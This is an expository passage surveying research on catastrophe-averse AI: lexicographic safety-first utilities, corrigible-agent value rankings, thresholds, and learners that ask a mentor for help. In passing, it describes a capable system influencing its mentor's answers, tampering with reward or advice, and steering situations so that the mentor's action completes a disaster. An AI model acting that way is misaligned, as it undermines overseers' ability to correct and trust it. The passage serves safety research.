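The continuity axiom implies that a large enough chance of a better outcome can outweigh a small enough chance of any loss. Suppose the possible outcomes are a profit of 100, a profit of 50 and a catastrophe. There must be some chance of catastrophe at which a gamble between 100 and the catastrophe is exactly as good as a certain 50. Anyone who would refuse the gamble at every chance of catastrophe above zero violates the axiom.

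In 1954, Hausner proved that the other three axioms still lead to a form of expected utility. Each outcome has a list of numbers instead of a single number, and outcomes are ranked by the first entry in which their lists differ. The ranking stays the same if we multiply an entry by a positive constant, or add a multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. Adding a later entry to an earlier one can change the ranking, so no amount of the good measured by the later entry converts into the good measured by the earlier one. Ordinary utility is the special case of a list with one entry.

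### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough if there is a single kind of catastrophe, which they write o†. Their Safety First axiom requires that, for any lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and any ε above zero,

ε·o† + (1 − ε)·p is worse than q.

Ranking catastrophe above every other loss violates continuity. Let p and q be safe lotteries, with p better than q, and mix p with the catastrophe o†. The mixture is worse than q if it contains any chance of o† and better than q if it contains none, so no mixture is exactly as good as q. This holds even if p is the best safe lottery and q the worst.

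If continuity still holds among safe outcomes, a safe outcome has the utility (0, u) and a catastrophe has (−1, 0). For a lottery with a probability s of staying safe and an expected utility of ū when it does, the average is

(s − 1, s·ū).

The lottery with the higher s wins, and ū matters only between lotteries with the same s.

In a sequence of events, a catastrophe cancels all the reward earned before it, so the reward from each event counts in proportion to the chance that the rest of the run stays safe. In Wu and colleagues' conservative bandit, by contrast, reward the learner has already earned allows it to take risks later.

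Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the order with a small diagram of states that an agent moves through in four steps. Leaving any of three coloured states brings a 10% chance of disaster, and grey states give a reward. From the green state, the best plan is to go left because that side is safer, even though it means giving up a high reward on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right, where it collects more reward. If going right from the red state added even a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, the agent would go left.

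Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic problem has a policy that takes one fixed action in each state and is optimal from every starting point. In a constrained Markov decision process, the best policy may have to randomise and can depend on where the run starts. They trace this difference to constrained problems violating the independence axiom as well as continuity. Their proof assumes that later events count for less than earlier ones in every entry of the utility. The Safety First utility doesn't discount catastrophes, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. This matters little for a run of fixed length, because we can work out the best actions backwards from the last step.

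A lexicographic order can also lead to different choices than a penalty or a risk limit. Suppose an agent can reach its target by a short path through a dangerous area or a long path around it. With a finite penalty or a risk limit above zero, the agent may take the short path, but with a lexicographic order it takes the long one. A risk limit of zero also rules out the short path, but if every path is dangerous, none meets the limit. With a lexicographic order, the agent would then take the least dangerous path, so the overseer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is achievable.

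### Learning a ranked policy

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops two families of learning methods for such rankings and proves that they converge. In the first, the learner estimates the long-run value of every action separately for each criterion. To choose an action, it keeps those whose value on the first criterion is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among those, it keeps the ones within τ of the best on the second criterion, and so on. The tolerance is necessary because estimates from data almost never tie exactly, even when the true values do.

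The method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the problem is finite, the rewards are bounded, and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. This presumably means the smallest nonzero difference, because the literal condition rules out exact ties, and the second criterion matters only when there are ties. Either way, the learner can't know this difference beforehand.

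With a larger tolerance τ, the final policy can fall short on the first criterion by up to τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, τ is 0.001 and the first criterion is the discounted chance of a disaster, the learner may accept a chance up to ten percentage points higher than necessary.

The second family trains a neural network's policy directly. It improves the first criterion, then improves the second while a penalty keeps the first from getting worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure has the same convergence guarantees as the ordinary algorithm it builds on. For many networks, those guarantees cover only convergence to a local optimum.

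Skalse and colleagues tested both families on three tasks, each with a safety penalty and a reward, and ran each task ten times. In a version of the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart, the lexicographic learners all became fairly safe, and one of them earned about as much reward as learners that ignored safety. In a grid with unsafe squares, that same learner was the safest of all but never earned any reward, while two others were about as safe as their competitors and earned the highest rewards. In the third task, a car had to drive through a busy junction, with a reward for arriving and a penalty for each collision. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues count this as failing gracefully, but an overseer who ranks collisions first would probably want a car that can't avoid them to stay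 parked.

Skalse and colleagues point out that none of this makes the learning itself safe. The convergence proof requires the learner to try the catastrophic actions repeatedly, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### Ranked values for a corrigible agent

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes building one by ranking five values: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. Nayebi argues that common training methods merge all norms into one learned score, which does not ensure that the agent will obey people when obedience conflicts with its task.

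Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with gaps between the weights. Let α₁ to α₅ be the weights, B the largest possible size of the task reward, and c the smallest possible penalty for an irreversible effect. The gaps must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

With B = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 work. The smallest irreversible effect then lowers the agent's total score by 2.1, and the task reward can never make up for this because it can change the score by at most 2. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off, an agent with such weights always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth, and pursues its task only within those limits.

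A weighted sum gives the same results as a strict ranking only if violations differ by at least some minimum amount. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of an irreversible effect has a penalty of at most a millionth, so α₄ would have to be over two million times α₅ to rule it out. For any fixed set of weights, the task reward can outweigh a small enough chance of an irreversible effect. The sum satisfies continuity, so it can't satisfy Safety First.

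The guarantee also weakens when the agent has to learn its values. In one round, the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the total error in the learned values and the agent's planning. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so a total error of 0.01, on a scale where deference alone is worth 34, allows up to an 11% chance of a violation.

A further theorem extends the result to many rounds, but only under very restrictive conditions. The safety margins must exceed a quantity proportional to γ/(1 − γ). Given how Nayebi defines the margins, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must give each round less than a ninth of the weight of the round before. The bound on the chance of a violation also grows by a factor of at least 1/γ with every round. Over ten rounds, it is more than 400 million times as large as for one. The theorem therefore offers almost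 no assurance for a long run, though the idea of keeping the safety scores separate from the task score doesn't depend on it.

### When every option carries some risk

A ranking that puts catastrophe first considers other losses only when actions tie on their chance of catastrophe. In practice, nearly every action has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and two actions hardly ever have exactly the same chance. Suppose an AI agent has two ways to fix a program, with chances of catastrophe of 1.0 and 1.1 in a trillion. Strict priority requires the first, even if the second is a far better fix. Nobody can measure such small chances, so the choice would in effect depend on estimation errors. Refusing to act doesn't avoid the problem, because inaction has a chance of catastrophe too.

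An infinite penalty in an ordinary utility function would be worse than a two-entry utility, because an option with a tiny chance of an infinitely bad outcome would have the same expected value as one certain to cause it. Tarsney calls this "Pascalian paralysis" in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. A two-entry utility at least distinguishes a small chance of catastrophe from a large one.

Moral philosophers have studied this problem in theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends it to every theory in which one reason always outweighs another, and argues that such a theory can treat an uncertain violation in only three ways:

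1. It can forbid any act with a chance of violation above zero. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, almost everything is then wrong, since any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten.
2. It can forbid only acts that are certain to be violations. Hardly anything is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply.
3. It can forbid acts whose chance of violation exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1.

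Some defenders of absolute rules try to make the first option work by restricting the rule to something the agent can be sure about. The doctrine of double effect, for instance, forbids harming innocent people intentionally but not always as a side effect, and people may seem to know their own intentions. Huemer replies that people can't be completely certain of their intentions. Even if they could, someone who intentionally harms a person would still have to ask how likely that person is to be innocent, and would face the same three options again.

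A computer system can follow a restricted rule more easily than a person can. With action masking, the software removes forbidden actions before the system chooses, so all the remaining actions tie on the first criterion and the system chooses by the second. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which deals with how neural networks might learn and preserve care, treats priority similarly, requiring only that every forbidden action score below the best permitted one. This approach works for harms that a designer can recognise from the action itself, such as a command to delete a database, but it does not address the remaining risk of the permitted actions.

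Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority and assign a violation a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of a violation has the weight p·W. Policy B causes 0.01 disasters per run on average and Policy A does 200 units of small harm, so an overseer will prefer A if they count a disaster as more than 20,000 units, which is only twice its nominal size. But finite weights do not remove the difficulty with tiny probabilities, because if W is astronomical, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a violation can still outweigh everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes domination by unlikely but enormous stakes as a problem for consequentialists and their opponents alike.

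### Thresholds and slack

Engineers usually relax the order so that more options count as tied. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways to do this. A threshold is absolute. For example, a traveller wants to arrive within 30 minutes and doesn't care how much sooner. Slack is relative to the best option, as when the traveller accepts a trip up to 20% longer than the fastest one.

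Thresholds and slack both bring back a rate of exchange between catastrophe and reward. Under a threshold of 1%, any gain in reward justifies raising the chance of catastrophe from zero to 0.9%, but no gain justifies raising it from 1% to 1.1%. Slack can also make a system's choice depend on an option it doesn't choose. Suppose the slack is one percentage point and a system can choose between a plan with a 0.8% risk and a more rewarding one with a 1.6% risk. It picks the second, which is within one point of the safest. If a third plan with no risk and little reward becomes available, the 1.6% plan is no longer within the slack, and the system switches to the 0.8% plan.

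Recent methods can preserve part of the strict order. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated robots on ranked subtasks. An action outside the slack allowed for a higher-ranked subtask gets a value of minus infinity, and the lowest-ranked subtask decides among the remaining actions. This lets them write the whole problem as a single reward. The result is consistent with Hausner's theorem because minus infinity isn't an ordinary number and the slack turns the ranking into a yes-or-no test.

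*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns from existing records, so the system doesn't have to cause harm in order to learn. It first trains a policy to minimize harm, then retrains it to maximize reward while keeping expected harm within a set limit. Yang, Liu and colleagues report fewer violations and better performance than constrained methods on driving and robotics benchmarks. But the second stage is itself a constrained problem, so the final policy may cause more harm than the first stage showed was necessary. During retraining, an adjustable penalty weight also determines how much extra reward offsets a given increase in harm.

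Most reinforcement learning calculates an action's value with the Bellman equation, as the immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. This method also doesn't work with thresholds, because it requires the best continuation to depend only on the present state. With a threshold, the best continuation can also depend on what happened earlier, as it does under static CVaR. Suppose the threshold for a whole run is a 1% chance of disaster, and the system reaches a shortcut with a 0.8% chance. The system can take the shortcut if it has taken no risk so far, but not if an earlier step carried a 0.5% chance, because the total would be about 1.3%.

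Tercan and Prabhu use a small maze to show how a learner can fail when it must meet a threshold on its first aim before considering its second. The first aim is to reach a goal, the only place that gives the first reward, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. If later rewards count for less, only the last step into the goal reaches the threshold. Everywhere else the learner falls short, so it takes the fastest route to the goal and ignores the bad tiles. If later rewards count in full, every action reaches the threshold because the goal can still be reached afterward, so the learner has no reason to go there.

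The alternative method adjusts the policy directly. When it improves a lower-ranked aim, it modifies each update to slightly improve the higher-ranked aims as well. In one maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time, and in another, 4 of 10 did. This is progress, because the older method fails completely on such problems, but with as few as 4 in 10 runs succeeding, an overseer would need to test each resulting policy before relying on it to put safety first.

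### Acts that pass separately and fail together

Another weakness of a threshold for single acts is that it can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised this objection to absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Killing a deliberate attacker is right, killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, and the marksman doesn't know which the skiers are. Suppose a shot is permissible if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible, but shooting both skiers is forbidden, because the chance that at least one is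 innocent is 17%.

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence of acts. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. If the threshold is a 1% chance of punishing an innocent person, a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001% seems more than careful enough. But after a million convictions near that level, it will almost certainly have punished an innocent person, so the rule would forbid nearly any justice system in a large society. If the threshold applied to each juror's record instead, the proof required for a conviction would depend on who sat on the jury.

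These results are less strange for an AI system. An overseer needs a limit on a whole run, and it is reasonable for a system that has already taken risks to become more careful. Where to draw the boundary is still a problem. A hundred copies of a system can each meet the threshold and together still be likely to cause a catastrophe, just as a hundred runs of Policy B can each have a VaR of zero.

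Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by arguing that constraints come from the status of individual persons, not of groups. On their view, the marksman owes each skier a low enough chance of wrongful death and owes nothing further to the pair. Huemer objects that this makes it too easy to endanger many people at once. With a threshold of 10%, a soldier would be forbidden to shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, but allowed to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each civilian's risk is only 10%.

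The individual-rights defence is even weaker for catastrophes that threaten everyone. The marksman's two shots endanger different people, but when an AI system could cause a global disaster, each of its risky decisions endangers the same people. Each person's risk therefore builds up over the run, and Huemer notes that the paradox returns whenever several acts endanger the same person.

Tarsney defends thresholds differently, in response to the complaint that any particular number is arbitrary. The defense derives a threshold from a principle that almost everyone accepts, which is to reject stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint a house but would rather watch a game. Keeping a promise has infinite value,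 breaking one has infinitely negative value, and without a promise the game is worth 20 and painting 5. Painting dominates the game exactly when the probability of having promised is at least 50%.

Tarsney concedes that 50% is far too lax for grave wrongs such as punishing the innocent, and treats it as a minimum to which other principles might add. The argument also applies poorly to catastrophes, because it gives infinite value to doing one's duty, whereas an ordinary day without a catastrophe has only ordinary value. If painting were worth 5 whether or not there was a promise, it would dominate the game only when the promise was certain. But Tarsney notes that enough background uncertainty about the value of every option can restore a threshold, possibly one close to zero.

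For combined acts, Tarsney proposes to judge each choice separately and derive the verdict on a sequence from those judgments. If the marksman could shoot the skiers separately, shooting both is permitted, even with a single bullet, because it still involves two choices. But if the only options are to shoot both with one bullet or neither, the marksman has just one choice, its risk is 17%, and shooting is forbidden. Tarsney accepts as a real drawback that whether the marksman may fire the same bullet depends on whether separate shots were possible. The drawback is much more serious for a system that makes many decisions. With a threshold of one in 10,000 for each decision, the proposal would permit 10,000 decisions just below it, although together they would have about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe.

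## Keeping the total chance of catastrophe small by asking for help

To keep the total chance of catastrophe small, a system has to take less risk per decision the longer the run lasts. It can't learn which actions are safe by trial and error, because the first error may be catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can instead ask a trusted mentor to show it what to do in its current situation. They prove that the learner can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The proof assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and that the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern.

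### Multiplying chances instead of adding losses

In round t, the learner sees a situation xₜ and takes an action yₜ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, even if the risks in different rounds are related. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

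Regret = Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

with both products running from t = 1 to T. This is the mentor's chance of a safe run minus the learner's.

Plaut and colleagues want this total to go to zero as T grows, a property they call subconstant regret. This is much stricter than the no-regret standard, which limits only the average. The table compares the two standards when the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the learner has the same small risk of causing one in every round.

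| Chance of catastrophe per decision | Total chance over 10,000 decisions | Total chance over 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1/T | 63% | 63% |
| 1/T² | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The chance of catastrophe per decision goes to zero in every row, so all three learners would pass a test of average regret. A risk of 1/√T per decision corresponds to the √T regret rate that counts as good in the low-stakes setting. Over 10,000 decisions, that is a 1% risk each time, and the chance of a safe run is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. To keep the total chance of catastrophe small, the risk per decision has to fall faster than 1/T.

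Subconstant regret is a comparison between runs of different lengths. Within one run, the total chance of catastrophe can only rise. The learner therefore sets its caution according to the run's length, T, and is more careful from the start of a longer run.

A cap on the chance of disaster in a run, like the 0.1% limit that excluded Policy B, restricts the same quantity. But the learner here never observes a payoff, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that meets the assumptions, and nobody has to define catastrophe in advance or put a number on harm.

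### Why occasional questions are not enough

A learner that asks in every round is exactly as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work, so Plaut and colleagues also require the number of questions to grow more slowly than T. Their first theorem is that, without further conditions, no learner can meet both demands. In the worst case, the regret of any learner that asks so few questions approaches 1, which means the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe and the learner almost certainly causes one. This is true even if the situations are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them beforehand.

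The proof builds a problem in which answers don't carry over from one place to another:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe.
2. The safe action always has a payoff of 1. The other action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls steadily towards the middle, where it is 1 − L/(2f). Here f is the number of sections and L is the slope.
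3. Because the two payoffs are equal at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without any sudden jump in risk. A question in one section reveals nothing about the others.
4. In a section where it has never asked, the learner can only guess, and on average it is wrong half the time.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of decisions. With fewer sections than questions, the learner could ask in every section. With as many sections as decisions, each mistake would add so little risk that, if L is 1, a learner who was always wrong would still have at least a 61% chance of a safe run. Between these limits, mistakes can be both frequent and dangerous. With L still at 1, a learner that asks 100 questions in 10,000 decisions has about a 5% chance of a safe run if there are 200 sections. If it asks 1,000 questions in a million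 decisions and there are 2,000 sections, the chance is less than one in a trillion.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The positive result depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. For any two situations x and x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them when n numbers describe each situation. Suppose the learner is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in x′. The formula limits the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe to L times the distance.

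This isn't sufficient by itself, because the problem with the sections also satisfies it. The mentor's policy must also belong to a class that the learner knows and that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues allow two versions of this condition. The stricter one requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner if the learner sees the right answer after each guess. The guarantee then holds for any sequence of situations.

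The other version requires only a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. However, it also requires the situations to be partly random, so that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. The difference matters for rules such as "operate if the reading is above a cut-off". The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing readings closer and closer to the cut-off.

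With two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the run, the learner replaces the class by a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
2. In each round, with a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. This is a form of exponential weights, the rule that Hartline analyses.
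3. In the other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action that this policy proposes.
4. It looks through its records for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even this one is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and adds the answer to its records.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

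The weights keep mistakes rare, and the check against the records limits the loss from each one. The learner acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a nearby situation, so local generalisation caps the loss at L times the set distance. The action has to match because a nearby case in which the mentor did something else gives no information about the loss from the proposed action.

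The learner makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, and the set distance is T^(−2/(2n+1)). Multiplying them gives the rate for regret. With d as the Littlestone or VC dimension and D as the largest distance between two situations in the run, the bounds are of order

Regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

Questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ).

Both meet the goal, since total regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero, but they do so slowly. If one number describes each situation and T is 10,000, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 22 mistakes that each add 0.2% to the chance of catastrophe, or roughly 5% in total, and it asks about 2,200 questions. With ten numbers per situation, the total chance of catastrophe is 65% and the learner asks 8,000 questions. Reducing the 65% to 1% would take 10⁴² decisions. A photograph or a page of text needs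 far more than ten numbers, so for most modern AI systems the theorem shows what is possible in principle but gives no usable figure.

### Earning reward when actions are irreversible

A system that only avoids catastrophe may still do its job badly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward in Markov decision processes where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the system. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

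Many definitions of regret miss this problem because they compare the learner with the best policy from the learner's current state. A learner that has entered Hell has no further regret, since all actions there are equally good. The 2024 model has a milder version of this weakness because it evaluates the mentor and the learner on the same sequence of situations. If the learner's early actions lead somewhere dangerous even for the mentor, the benchmark falls too. In the follow-up, the mentor and the learner start from the same state but then follow separate trajectories. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1, which is close to the maximum.

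Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts. One compares the learner's actions with the mentor's in the states the learner visits. The other compares those states with the ones the mentor would have reached, which is where irreversible damage shows up. To limit the second part, they apply local generalisation to the chances of moving from one state to another, and treat any shift in these chances as a possible catastrophe. If R bounds the learner's total excess risk of catastrophe over the run, the learner's chance of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R in each round. A round is worth at most 1 unit of reward, so total regret is at most (T + 1)R.

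The algorithm needs no new parts for this, and any good online learner can replace the exponential weights. Because R goes to zero, regret grows more slowly than T. The new guarantee is therefore about average regret, but in a setting where one wrong action can ruin everything that follows. If the mentor is optimal, the guarantee also implies that the learner becomes less likely to fall into a trap early in a run as T grows, because such a fall adds regret proportional to T.

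Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to other factors, where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers describe each situation. For 10,000 decisions, the formula gives 1,000 when n is 1 and about 6,600 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is barely below T for large n. They suggest that examples collected beforehand could help, since the learner currently has to cover the whole space of situations with its own questions.

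### Learning from a prior and a mentor

Earlier work relied on a prior, a set of hypotheses about the world with a probability for each. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the learner a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. The mentor never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. (Kosoy had earlier required the best action to be the mentor's most likely one.) The learner draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers, because anything the mentor might do is safe. Otherwise it lets the mentor act.

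The method needs few questions. If the discount factor γ makes about 10,000 future rounds matter, regret is of order 1,000 and the mentor has to act about ten times, ignoring constants. But both bounds also grow as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so a thousand hypotheses multiply them by about 32,000. The method is practical only if the designers can reduce the possible worlds to a short list that contains the true one. In exchange, the learner can approach the best possible performance even if the mentor seldom acts optimally, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner matches the mentor.

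*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses, which can include every world that a computer program could simulate. The agent collects the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of them. It hands control to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy could earn nothing in the worst case.

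The proof that this agent avoids new kinds of disaster uses an invented world for each event E. That world matches the real one exactly until E happens, and afterwards gives no reward ever again. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can count against the invented world relative to the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the invented world stays among the hypotheses, and any action that would trigger E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide. The chance that it ever triggers E before the mentor does is at most

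(1 − β) / w,

where w is the invented world's probability at the start.

Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, which is a great advantage over a list of forbidden actions. But they have to choose β without knowing w. If w is one in a billion and they want a 1% limit, the agent must consider enough hypotheses to cover all but one part in 100 billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, but they don't show how long either takes. The agent also takes far too much computation to run, except with very simple sets of hypotheses.

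*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) improves on the first of these limits. It describes a Bayesian agent whose total regret against the best of several mentors grows more slowly than T, and whose own optimising never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does. Versions that a real computer could run and ways to stop the agent from building an unsafe successor remain future work.

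### A judge who works before the system acts

In other settings there is no time to ask. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) assumes a judge who can label any record of observations and actions, real or invented, as catastrophic or not, but who isn't available while the system acts. The learner therefore has to use the judge in advance. Before each real episode, it searches all possible environments for one in which its current policy leads to a catastrophe. When it finds one, it adds the record to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeats the search until it finds none. A competent learner needs only a limited number of these corrections.

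This procedure needs no prior, but the search takes exponentially long. Christiano proposes training a second AI system to look for the failures, but warns that this has serious problems and probably can't work on its own. The method also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called this a strong assumption in a comment on the post. If the judge looks only at outcomes, no such policy exists, because an environment can produce a catastrophic outcome regardless of what the system does. The judge therefore has to assess the system's actions, or somebody has to limit what the environment can do.

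### What the mentor has to be good at

All the guarantees for learners with a mentor are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor is as risky as Policy B, a perfect imitator will be too. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 paper, writing that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. Human mentors also misjudge situations, and the theorems cover this only if the errors are part of the policy the learner is trying to match.

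Overseers also need a mentor who is safe in the situations the agent creates, not only in those the mentor would reach alone. An example in Cohen and Hutter's paper suggests this requirement, although they use it for a different purpose. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns more reward. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that somebody is favouring heads. The mentor alone would rarely cause E, but once the agent makes some of the choices, E is certain to happen. Their theorem then implies that, if the agent is sufficiently pessimistic, the mentor will usually make the choice that finally triggers E. An agent can thus create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor is the final step in a disaster.

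The methods require different skills from the mentor. Christiano's judge has to recognise catastrophic actions, but Christiano notes that a powerful system's worst actions may look harmless to a person. The judge should therefore be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. The other methods are less demanding because the mentor only has to act safely. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but we can still trust them not to carry it out by accident, because it is complicated. However, strong pessimism can also rule out beneficial actions because they are unprecedented, and these are the kind of action for which people would want a system more capable than themselves.

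Kosoy's approach can also work when a danger already exists and the mentor can't remove it. *Catastrophe mitigation using DRL* allows some states to be dangerous and requires the mentor to avoid all lasting harm only in the safe ones. In its example, the danger ends when somebody enters the right n-digit binary code, and every step until then carries a small chance of disaster. The mentor can tell whether a complete code is right but searches for it at random, which takes about 2ⁿ steps, so for large n the disaster almost certainly comes first. The learner starts from a fixed list of hypotheses about the code, so it can propose candidates to the mentor, who rejects the wrong ones.

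The learner's chance of failure then goes to zero as n grows, but the bound falls only as n^(−1/4) and is still about 0.3 for a 100-digit code. The example also depends on a mentor who can check a solution without being able to find one. Many mathematical proofs can be checked this way, but it is much less clear that a plan for running a company or a piece of safety research can be. A capable system might also try to influence the mentor's answers. According to *New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Kosoy's work, a variant of the method prevents tampering with the reward or the advice under certain assumptions.

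### Whether distance reflects danger

Local generalisation fails where a small difference changes what is safe. On an X-ray, a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. Plaut and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the case would place the two spots far apart. The learner only has to measure how far the present situation is from the closest relevant one in its records. It doesn't need the description itself or the value of L.

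This is still a demanding requirement, because the theorem needs exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. For example, changing one character in a file path can turn a routine clean-up command into one that deletes a database. A distance measure based on the text would treat the two commands as nearly identical. Basing the measure on consequences would avoid this, but would require most of the knowledge the learner lacks. A designer could instead keep the text-based measure and accept a very large L, but L multiplies the bound on regret.

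Removing local generalisation doesn't work either. Without it, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, so the learner would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner that asks few questions can't do this, even when the class has finite VC dimension and the situations are partly random.

### Doing without a reliable mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain from acting. The learner starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions but is unpredictable elsewhere, and experiments only where an error can't be catastrophic. Its regret grows more slowly than T if the situations are independent draws from one distribution. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, the learner can't experiment safely, and this slower growth is impossible. Abstaining must also be safe, which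 it is for a program that recommends treatments but not for one that is landing an aircraft.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the experts but allows them to be wrong in predictable ways. A weather model that always forecasts too high a temperature is still useful to a learner that subtracts the error. The algorithm learns such corrections while it decides which experts are worth querying, with regret of order √T log T. But it sees the true outcome after every round, and its losses are bounded and add up across rounds. If a mentor's errors could be catastrophic, the learner would have to survive them before it could learn to correct for them.

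## Heavy-tailed harms

The guarantees for learners with a mentor limit the chance of a catastrophe, whatever its size. Most of the other guarantees depend on the largest loss that one decision can cause, and CVaR depends on the average size of extreme losses. When harm is heavy-tailed, the chance that it exceeds x falls only as a power of x. The largest possible loss may then be unknown, and the average size of extreme losses may be infinite.

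### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of such harm is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is 1 unit, the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1,

where a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. With a = 1.5, losses above 1,000 units are 32 times as rare as losses above 100, but with a = 0.5 they are only 3.2 times as rare.

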